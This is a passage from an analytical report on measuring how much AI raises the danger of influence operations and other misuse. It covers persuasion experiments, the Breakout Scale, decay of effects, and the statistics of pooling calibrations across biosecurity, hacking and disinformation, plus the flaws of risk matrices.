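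After adopting AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. The researchers also showed 880 Americans a selection of its articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive than the older ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. An uplift ratio would therefore be about 1 for persuasiveness and 2.4 for output. Wack and colleagues didn't measure the uplift in readership, and something besides AI may have contributed to the rise in output.

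Even a perfect test of the AI-written articles might have missed their purpose. They probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. The stories that mattered were more than a dozen carefully crafted fabrications, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media.

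### Rating how far a campaign spreads

Investigators who find a campaign still running can't wait for a survey. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) rates a campaign by how far its material has travelled, which they can observe within hours. Brookings, the American think tank that published the scale, describes it as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread | Example |
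|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | Pro-Chinese accounts on three platforms that reacted only to one another |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the news media reported it |
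| 4 | The mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians and other prominent people | WikiLeaks offering to publish emails stolen by Russian military intelligence |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Resignations at the Democratic National Committee after the emails came out |

Nimmo designed the scale partly because raw totals are misleading. News outlets reported that 126 million Facebook users might have seen the Internet Research Agency's material, but that number excluded other platforms. The agency posted more than 9 million tweets, but more of them were in Russian than in English, so the total is a poor measure of its influence on Americans. Counts can also include fake accounts that share one another's posts.

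The categories rank campaigns but don't measure the distances between them, so averaging or dividing the ratings would be meaningless. A campaign can also get a high rating without doing much harm. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, and one invitation encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally, about 60 came to the other, and nobody was hurt. The operation still seems to meet the definition of Category 6, because people turned up.

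The scale can also rate a campaign too low. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale doesn't suit operations that can succeed without a wide audience. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a company had used its Claude model to run fake social media personas that promoted clients' political views. The company used them to build relationships and join communities, not to go viral. A campaign whose persona slowly wins the trust of 200 local activists might never rate above Category 1.

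Persuasion experiments don't measure how many people an influence campaign reaches. The scale could help to estimate this, unlike DISARM, the catalogue of influence techniques, but an evaluator would first need to convert the scale's categories into numbers of people.

### Slow and cumulative harm

The researchers who think experiments overstate the danger have the better evidence on short-term changes of opinion. The only direct comparison found a tenfold gap, and the study of Russian accounts found no large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments produced some of the biggest effects, also doubt that many people would choose to discuss politics at length with a chatbot outside a survey.

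Other researchers worry about harms that a before-and-after survey isn't designed to detect, such as the effects of repetition. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people become more likely to believe a claim after seeing it several times. Propagandists already post identical messages from many accounts, and AI can reword each copy to make the repetition harder to notice.

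Velez and colleagues tested part of this idea, because their participants could see the same argument repeatedly. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. But participants saw basic income mentioned in only two or three conversations on average, far fewer than a determined campaign would aim for, and eight weeks is short compared with the years over which people form political loyalties.

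Lost trust is even harder to measure. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Someone who has never seen a Russian post can still conclude from the news that the election was unfair, so publicity about a campaign might do more damage than the campaign itself. Comparing people who saw the posts with people who didn't would miss this harm, because it would reach both groups.

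Eady and colleagues argue for this possibility but don't measure it. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to read one of two news reports about a foreign campaign, one that stresses its huge reach and one that also says how little it seems to have changed, and then asking how much they trust the election result. Until such data exist, a metric should list lost trust as unknown, because leaving it out of the formula would amount to setting it at zero.

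### Settings that need local data

The audience affects both the size of a shift and its importance. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved supporters of the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, so a score based on supporters would be almost twice as high as one based on opponents. For mobilisation, the shift among people who already agree may be the one that matters.

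Each language needs its own data too. Most of these experiments took place in Britain or the United States, and the Indian results show that baselines from those countries may not hold elsewhere. A model may also write less naturally in a language when it had little training text in it. A test of Portuguese propaganda would need Portuguese-speaking readers and a comparison with what local propagandists already produce.

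To measure exposure, an evaluator needs to know how many real people saw the material, how often they saw it and how closely they attended to it. Platforms hold much of this information. Outsiders usually have to rely on volunteers who share their feeds, and even then can't tell which posts a person read.

Estimates of how long effects last vary widely:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
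|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Five weeks | 57% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Three weeks | 60% |

The table shows that a single rate of decay wouldn't fit even three chatbot experiments. It can't show why some effects lasted longer, because the experiments used different models, topics and scales. None of them followed people for a year, though a year is more relevant to a campaign that starts long before an election.

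The metric should also account for countermeasures by platforms and hosting companies. Suppose a fake news site lasts 30 days before someone takes it down, and its operators need another 30 days to build a replacement. They are online half the time. If AI cuts the rebuilding time to five days, they are online 86% of the time and could reach about 70% more readers with articles that are no more persuasive, assuming a new site attracts readers as quickly as the old one did. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators soon had several similar sites running, but how many readers followed them is unknown.

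Evaluators can't determine from data what counts as harm. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A metric based only on how much a model changes people's views would rate those conversations as more dangerous than the ones about basic income.

Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever a model uses a tactic meant to bypass someone's reasoning, such as inventing a deadline, even if the tactic fails. Outcome harm occurs when the person adopts a belief or makes a choice that is against their own interests. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A failed attempt to frighten someone into changing their vote would count as process harm, but the Act probably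 wouldn't prohibit it.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Yet telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. An evaluator could publish the shift in opinion and the share of false claims side by side. Combining them into one score would mean deciding whether a model that moves people by 12 points with mostly true claims is worse than one that moves them by 6 points with mostly false ones, and people with different views of free speech will disagree about that.

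## Savings and errors from a shared calibration

Calibrating a metric separately in biosecurity, cybersecurity and disinformation would take three sets of trials, and evaluators would have to repeat them as models improve. A shared calibration would need fewer trials, and it could be more accurate when each domain has little data. But it could also be badly wrong in one domain without anyone noticing.

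### What sharing would save

The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took about 22,600 hours of participants' time. In its account of the trial, METR proposes two such trials a year, which would cost $3.8 million. At that price, separate programmes for three domains would cost $11.4 million a year, and one shared programme would save $7.6 million. The real saving would probably be smaller, because hacking and persuasion experiments don't need a laboratory.

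The main constraint may be staff rather than money. According to METR, it is harder to find people who can design the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit volunteers and run the study for weeks. Developers also tend to have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a formula already calibrated for all three domains would help them.

The savings look larger for the index that Vaccaro and colleagues sketch for comparing safe and dangerous tasks. A shared version would need 18 weights, and three separate versions would need 54. Including the two parameters of the validity curve raises these totals to 20 and 60. Evaluators need at least as many task pairs as weights and have to measure uplift on both tasks in each pair, so a shared index would require at least 36 measurements and three separate ones at least 108. If each measurement cost a tenth as much as the laboratory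 trial, the totals would be $6.8 million and $20.5 million. Testing several tasks in one trial would lower both totals, but reliable weights would take far more than the minimum number of pairs.

A shared calibration could also make reports easier to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that AI companies use incompatible tasks, marking criteria and reporting practices. They want government institutes to keep secure registries of results and combine data from different developers to detect industry-wide rises in dangerous capabilities early. Combining the data would be simpler if every entry used the same scale.

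With a shared calibration, a government could divide its safety budget more consistently. If another $1 million prevents five units of danger from hacking but only one from disinformation, moving money from countering disinformation to preventing hacking reduces the total danger. The government can't make this comparison if a unit means something different in each domain.

A fixed metric also leaves developers less room to choose a flattering one. If five defensible metrics each have an independent 20% chance of making a dangerous model look safe, a developer who calculates all five before choosing which to publish has a 67% chance of finding at least one reassuring result.

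Some of these benefits don't require shared weights, though. A regulator can stop developers from choosing a metric after seeing the results by making them register one in advance, and the metric can differ by domain. Two companies' biology reports can be comparable even if hacking reports use another scale. Only the budget comparison and the smaller number of trials depend on sharing weights between domains.

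METR's account treats the biology trial as informative about many kinds of threat, partly because benchmark scores seem highly correlated across domains. But that correlation may only reflect general progress, so it doesn't show that the same weights would work in every domain.

### When pooling helps

Pooling means combining data from several domains to estimate a single value for all of them. It reduces random error because there are more data, but it introduces bias if the domains' true values differ. Statisticians compare the two using expected squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth over many repetitions of a study:

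expected squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose an index has a weight for technical expertise, and each domain's own study estimates it without bias and with a variance of 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2. Averaging three independent studies cuts the variance to 0.04 ÷ 3, or about 0.013, but it biases each domain's estimate by the distance between that domain's true weight and the average of the three true weights. Pooling therefore lowers a domain's expected squared error only if 0.013 plus the square of that distance is less than 0.04, so the distance must be less than about 0.16.

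If the true weights are 0.8 in biology, 0.6 in hacking and 0.1 in disinformation, their average is 0.5:

| Domain | True weight | Distance from the average | Squared error, separate | Squared error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Hacking | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Disinformation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Total | | | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Pooling the data improves the estimate only for hacking. The total error is two and a half times as large as with separate estimates, even though the pooled estimate uses three times as much data.

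Whether pooling helps depends on how much data each domain has. If the studies were so small that each had a variance of 0.36, pooling would help all three domains, because even an estimate with a bias of 0.4 would be better than one with a typical error of 0.6. If the studies were four times as large as in the table, pooling would help none of them. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) similarly concludes that pooling is most likely to reduce error when a group's own estimate is noisy and the common average is close to that group's true value.

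Biosecurity has little data on dangerous tasks, which makes pooling attractive but also makes it hard to tell whether biology is close enough to the average for pooling to work.

### Partial pooling

Evaluators don't have to choose between one shared weight and three unrelated ones. Partial pooling pulls each domain's estimate part of the way towards the average:

new estimate = B × own estimate + (1 − B) × average

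B = τ² ÷ (τ² + v)

Here *v* is the variance of the domain's own estimate, and τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true values between domains. If the domains are nearly identical, τ² and B are close to zero and every domain gets the average. If they are very different, B is close to 1 and each domain keeps its own estimate. *Income, education, and other poverty-related variables* (2023) explains these models in detail and describes complete pooling and no pooling as their two extreme cases.

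With a τ² of 0.12 and a *v* of 0.04, B is 0.75. If the three studies estimated the true weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 exactly, partial pooling would add error by changing them to 0.725, 0.575 and 0.2. But real estimates contain random error, and pulling them towards the average removes some of it. Over many repetitions, the squared error would average 0.034 in biology, 0.029 in hacking and 0.038 in disinformation, all slightly lower than the 0.04 from separate estimates.

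Nobody knows τ², and three domains are too few to estimate it well. Evaluators would usually take the variance of the three estimates and subtract the part due to random error. If the estimates had a variance of 0.16, subtracting 0.04 would give the correct 0.12. But with only three values from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for that 0.16 runs from about 0.04 to 6.3. B could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 99%, so the data hardly help evaluators choose between almost complete pooling and almost none.

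The estimate of τ² can also be zero even when the domains really differ. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) warns that this happens often when there are few studies. In the example, there is about a 22% chance that the three estimates would differ no more than expected from random error alone, in which case the formula would pool them completely. With 20 domains, that chance would be less than 0.1%.

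Statisticians usually deal with this by adding a prior, an assumption about how large τ² is likely to be, made before they see the data. With so few groups, the choice of prior can determine the result. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) describes two common priors with opposite effects. One, often mistaken for neutral, strongly favours very small differences between groups, which leads to more pooling. The other spreads the probability evenly and can give implausibly large differences with only three groups, which leads to less pooling. For small numbers of groups, *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) suggests a third family, the half-t, which makes extreme values unlikely without ruling them out.

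Experts could supply the missing information. *The Quantification of Replicability* suggests asking for the most that the results of two comparable studies could differ. Here, the question would be how much the same weight could differ between two domains. If experts expected a gap of more than 1 only one time in 20, τ² would be about 0.13 and B about 76%. If they expected a gap of more than 0.5 only one time in 20, B would fall to 45%. With the true weights in the example, using this second estimate would raise the expected errors to 0.046 in biology and 0.067 in disinformation, both higher than with no pooling.

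Evaluators could also get more groups by splitting the domains into smaller areas, such as phishing, break-ins to company networks and attacks on power stations. This would help show how much weights vary within hacking. It would be less useful for measuring the gap between hacking and virology, because there would still be only three domains.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that partial pooling across the laboratory trial's five biology tasks changed the uplift ratio for the three core tasks from 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) to 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The data from the other tasks made the estimate more precise and turned an apparent disadvantage into an apparent benefit. The other statistical models the researchers tried gave similar overall averages but different results for individual tasks. Pooling these tasks is reasonable if help with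 growing cells is a good guide to help with assembling DNA. Sharing data between a virus test and a propaganda test would require a much bolder assumption.

Pooling can reduce total error even when the quantities are unrelated. The James–Stein estimator, a forerunner of these methods, pulls estimates of three or more quantities towards a value chosen in advance, which guarantees a lower total expected squared error than estimating each one separately. If the estimates are pulled towards their own average instead, the guarantee requires at least four quantities, and there are only three domains here.

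The guarantee also covers only the total error. TU Berlin's *James–Stein Estimation* gives the example of the baseball player Roberto Clemente, whose estimated batting average became less accurate after statisticians pulled it towards other players' averages. Clemente was an exceptionally good hitter, and pooling tends to make estimates of exceptional cases less accurate. A regulator who cares most about biological catastrophes shouldn't accept a worse estimate for biology to reduce the total error.

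### Errors that a shared score can hide

The average so far counts each domain equally, but eight of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list concern biological, chemical or related weapons, and the ninth concerns hacking. A shared weight that gave every evaluation the same influence would be (8 × 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 9, or 0.78. This is close to the correct value for biology but nearly eight times too high for disinformation.

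More biology trials would reduce the shared weight's margin of error and make it look more trustworthy, but it would still be just as wrong for disinformation. Fitting the metric to records of attacks instead of uplift trials would create the opposite problem, with far too little evidence from biology.

Errors can also cancel out when they are averaged across domains. In the earlier example, the pooled weight of 0.5 is 0.3 too low in biology, 0.1 too low in hacking and 0.4 too high in disinformation. The average error is zero, so an auditor who checked only for overall bias would find none. Auditors can avoid this by publishing the error in each domain, or at least by squaring the errors before averaging them.

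Sharing a calibration also makes flaws less frequent but more likely to affect all three domains at once. Suppose any calibration has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, such as a marking scheme that gives credit for confident nonsense. With three separate calibrations, there is a 27% chance that at least one domain has a flaw and a 0.1% chance that all three do. With a shared calibration, both chances are 10%, so a failure in every domain is a hundred times more likely. Repairing a flaw in the shared calibration fixes it in every domain, but a developer who learned how to game the metric could also do so in all three.

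The harm from a missed danger differs greatly between domains. Suppose extra safeguards cost $10 million and would completely prevent the loss. If a missed biological threat would cost $10 billion, the safeguards are worth buying when the chance of such a threat is above 0.1%. If a missed wave of fraud would cost $100 million, they are worth buying only when the chance is above 10%. A shared threshold of 1% would be wrong for both. Decision-makers using it would not buy safeguards against a 0.5% chance of the biological loss, which has an expected cost of $50 million, but would spend $10 million to guard against a 2% chance of the fraud, which has an expected cost of $2 million.

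A similar calculation shows roughly how much error the savings could justify. If a shared metric saved $7.6 million a year, a rise of 0.00076 percentage points in the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar outbreak would cancel the saving. That rise is less than 1/200 of the 0.2% risk that the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey gave for a human-caused outbreak on roughly that scale.

The case for more biological trials has limits. Trials reduce the risk only if someone acts on the results, and a shared metric may be better than none in a domain that nobody would otherwise test. But saving a few million dollars is a weak reason to accept a less accurate biological threshold.

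### Terrorism and natural disasters on one scale

The United States has already considered putting very different threats on one scale. In the late 2000s, the Department of Homeland Security was trying to make its analyses of terrorism, hurricanes, floods and pandemics comparable. At Congress's request, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined six of the department's models and methods.

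The review distinguishes integrated risk analysis, which puts every risk on a common metric, from comparative risk analysis, which studies risks side by side in their own units. The committee advised the department to use comparative analysis. It called a single metric for widely different risks impractical and "likely to be inaccurate or misleading" given the methods then available.

The committee's reasons included differences in the evidence. Flood analysts have decades of river measurements and can check their models against real floods, but even in such mature fields, uncertainty by a factor of three to ten is common. Some terrorist attacks have no precedent, and terrorists change their plans in response to defences. The committee also pointed to social consequences that are hard to measure and to political reactions that have little to do with the number of casualties. A working paper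 from the department had concluded that the comparison was possible, but the committee noted that this conclusion rested on an informal poll of risk analysts who had chosen to take part.

The National Research Council also found numbers that looked more meaningful than they were. In one briefing, officials presented a protection score of 71 for a high metal fence with barbed wire and 13 for a six-foot wooden fence. Nobody from the department could say whether that ratio meant anything, but the officials went on to compare scores for other kinds of security. A maritime assessment gave its risk index to four significant figures.

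The department's model of biological terrorism was so complex that it needed many more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support. A universal threat metric might have the same problem. Officials at the health department, who used the model's results to plan medical defences, wanted the underlying data and intermediate results as well as the final scores. One official said these would allow "much better decisions", because staff could change the inputs and see which medicines would reduce the risk most.

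The precedent is only a partial match. All three kinds of AI misuse involve people who intend harm, so the contrast between a terrorist and a hurricane doesn't apply. But the evidence is just as uneven, and the harms differ at least as much. The review was also a committee's judgement rather than an experiment, and it didn't show that a common metric had led to worse decisions.

The committee's advice against common metrics applied to the department's abilities and the science of the time, and did not rule them out forever. For AI, though, the science is still not advanced enough to support them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as still at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls the existing quantitative studies fragmented and says that work on scenarios often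 has little connection with work on numbers.

A common scale can underrate harms it wasn't designed to measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on the same five levels of severity. The levels described harm to people and institutions, so they didn't suit the risk that AI systems themselves suffer. That risk received low ratings, and the researchers left it out of their charts because readers might think the experts considered it unimportant. A scale based on deaths and dollars could also underrate lost trust in elections.

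The National Research Council was more hopeful about comparing ways to reduce risk. Training public health staff to detect outbreaks would help against both a biological attack and a new strain of flu, so a planner can compare that option with others without first deciding which threat is worse. A similar approach might work for AI, where checking the identity of customers who want unrestricted access to a model could hinder fraudsters, propagandists and people planning biological attacks. A developer could estimate the benefit in each domain separately and see whether the total justifies the cost.

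### Rankings that come out backwards

Organisations that can't measure risks precisely often use a risk matrix, a table with categories of frequency along one side, categories of severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. It is easy to apply to any kind of threat. The World Health Organization has adopted the method for public health emergencies, and Britain's National Health Service has its own version.

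*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that risk matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that they can do worse than random guessing when severe events tend to be rare. A comparison of biological attacks with fraud fits that pattern, because the attacks are more severe but rarer.

The simplest case is a matrix with two categories on each side. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything from 0.5 up counts as high, and the true risk is frequency multiplied by severity. A threat that is high on one side and low on the other gets a medium rating, and a threat that is low on both gets a low rating. Consider a group of threats in which frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity:

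| Severity | Frequency | Rating | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

The threat with the higher rating is the smaller risk. The same is true of every pair in this group with one medium and one low rating, so an official would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

Reversals this complete depend on an unusually tidy relationship between frequency and severity. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix didn't put any of the 12 in the wrong order. Reversals appeared only after they added four artificial infections based on the same data. Two of these, with calculated risks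 of 0.21 and 0.5, got a medium rating, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 got a low one.

Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using matrices, as long as they understand the flaw and don't let the ratings decide everything. However, the real data did show another problem Cox had described, since infections rated "low" had risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and clearly rank fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A shared scale from "low" to "critical" could similarly put a minor phishing tool and a serious biological threat in the same category.

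Accurate scores for every threat wouldn't be enough to divide a budget well. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, points out that working down a list of priorities can conflict with choosing the best combination when the benefits are uncertain and correlated. Suppose an agency can afford two of three safeguards. The first two each have a 50% chance of preventing $10 million in losses, but both rely on the same detection software, so they succeed or fail together. The third has an independent 50% chance of preventing $9 million. If the agency follows the ranking, it will buy the first two and get nothing half the time. If it replaces the second with the third, its average benefit falls from $10 million to $9.5 million, but the chance of getting nothing falls to 25%. A cautious agency would probably prefer the first and third safeguards, but it couldn't identify that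 combination from a ranking of individual scores.

### A mixed design and a test for it

A sensible compromise would be to share the parts that take a lot of work to build but are easy to check. Evaluators in all three domains could use the same written descriptions of task features, the same rules for running trials and the same reporting format. Each domain would have its own baseline and threshold. The weights would come from partial pooling, and evaluators would publish the assumed τ² so that readers could see how much each domain's weights depended on data from the others. They would also publish every component of the score, as the National Research Council recommends for any analysis that combines several kinds of harm into one figure.

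Evaluators would test the design by setting aside some tasks in every domain, including harmless laboratory work in biology, before fitting the weights. They would then predict uplift on those tasks with separate, fully pooled and partially pooled weights, and compare the errors within each domain. If partial pooling did worse than separate weights in disinformation, they should stop using it there, even if the total error across the three domains had fallen. They should also count the dangerous models that the metric wrongly cleared, because the average error can be small even when a few errors are very harmful.

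The test needs a lot of data to detect errors reliably. Suppose the shared weight is 0.5 but the true weight in disinformation is 0.1. A new study of the same size as the original, with a typical error of 0.2, would find a statistically significant discrepancy only about 52% of the time. In biology, where the shared weight is wrong by 0.3, it would find one about 32% of the time. A study four times as large would raise these figures to 98% and 85%. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance on the largest error they can tolerate in each domain, probably a smaller one in biology, and keep the shared weight only if the new data rule out anything larger.

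If a shared calibration fails in one domain, the other two could still share one. Without disinformation, the average weight for biology and hacking would be 0.7, which is 0.1 from each true value. Pooling the two would give an expected squared error of 0.03 in each, compared with 0.04 for separate estimates.
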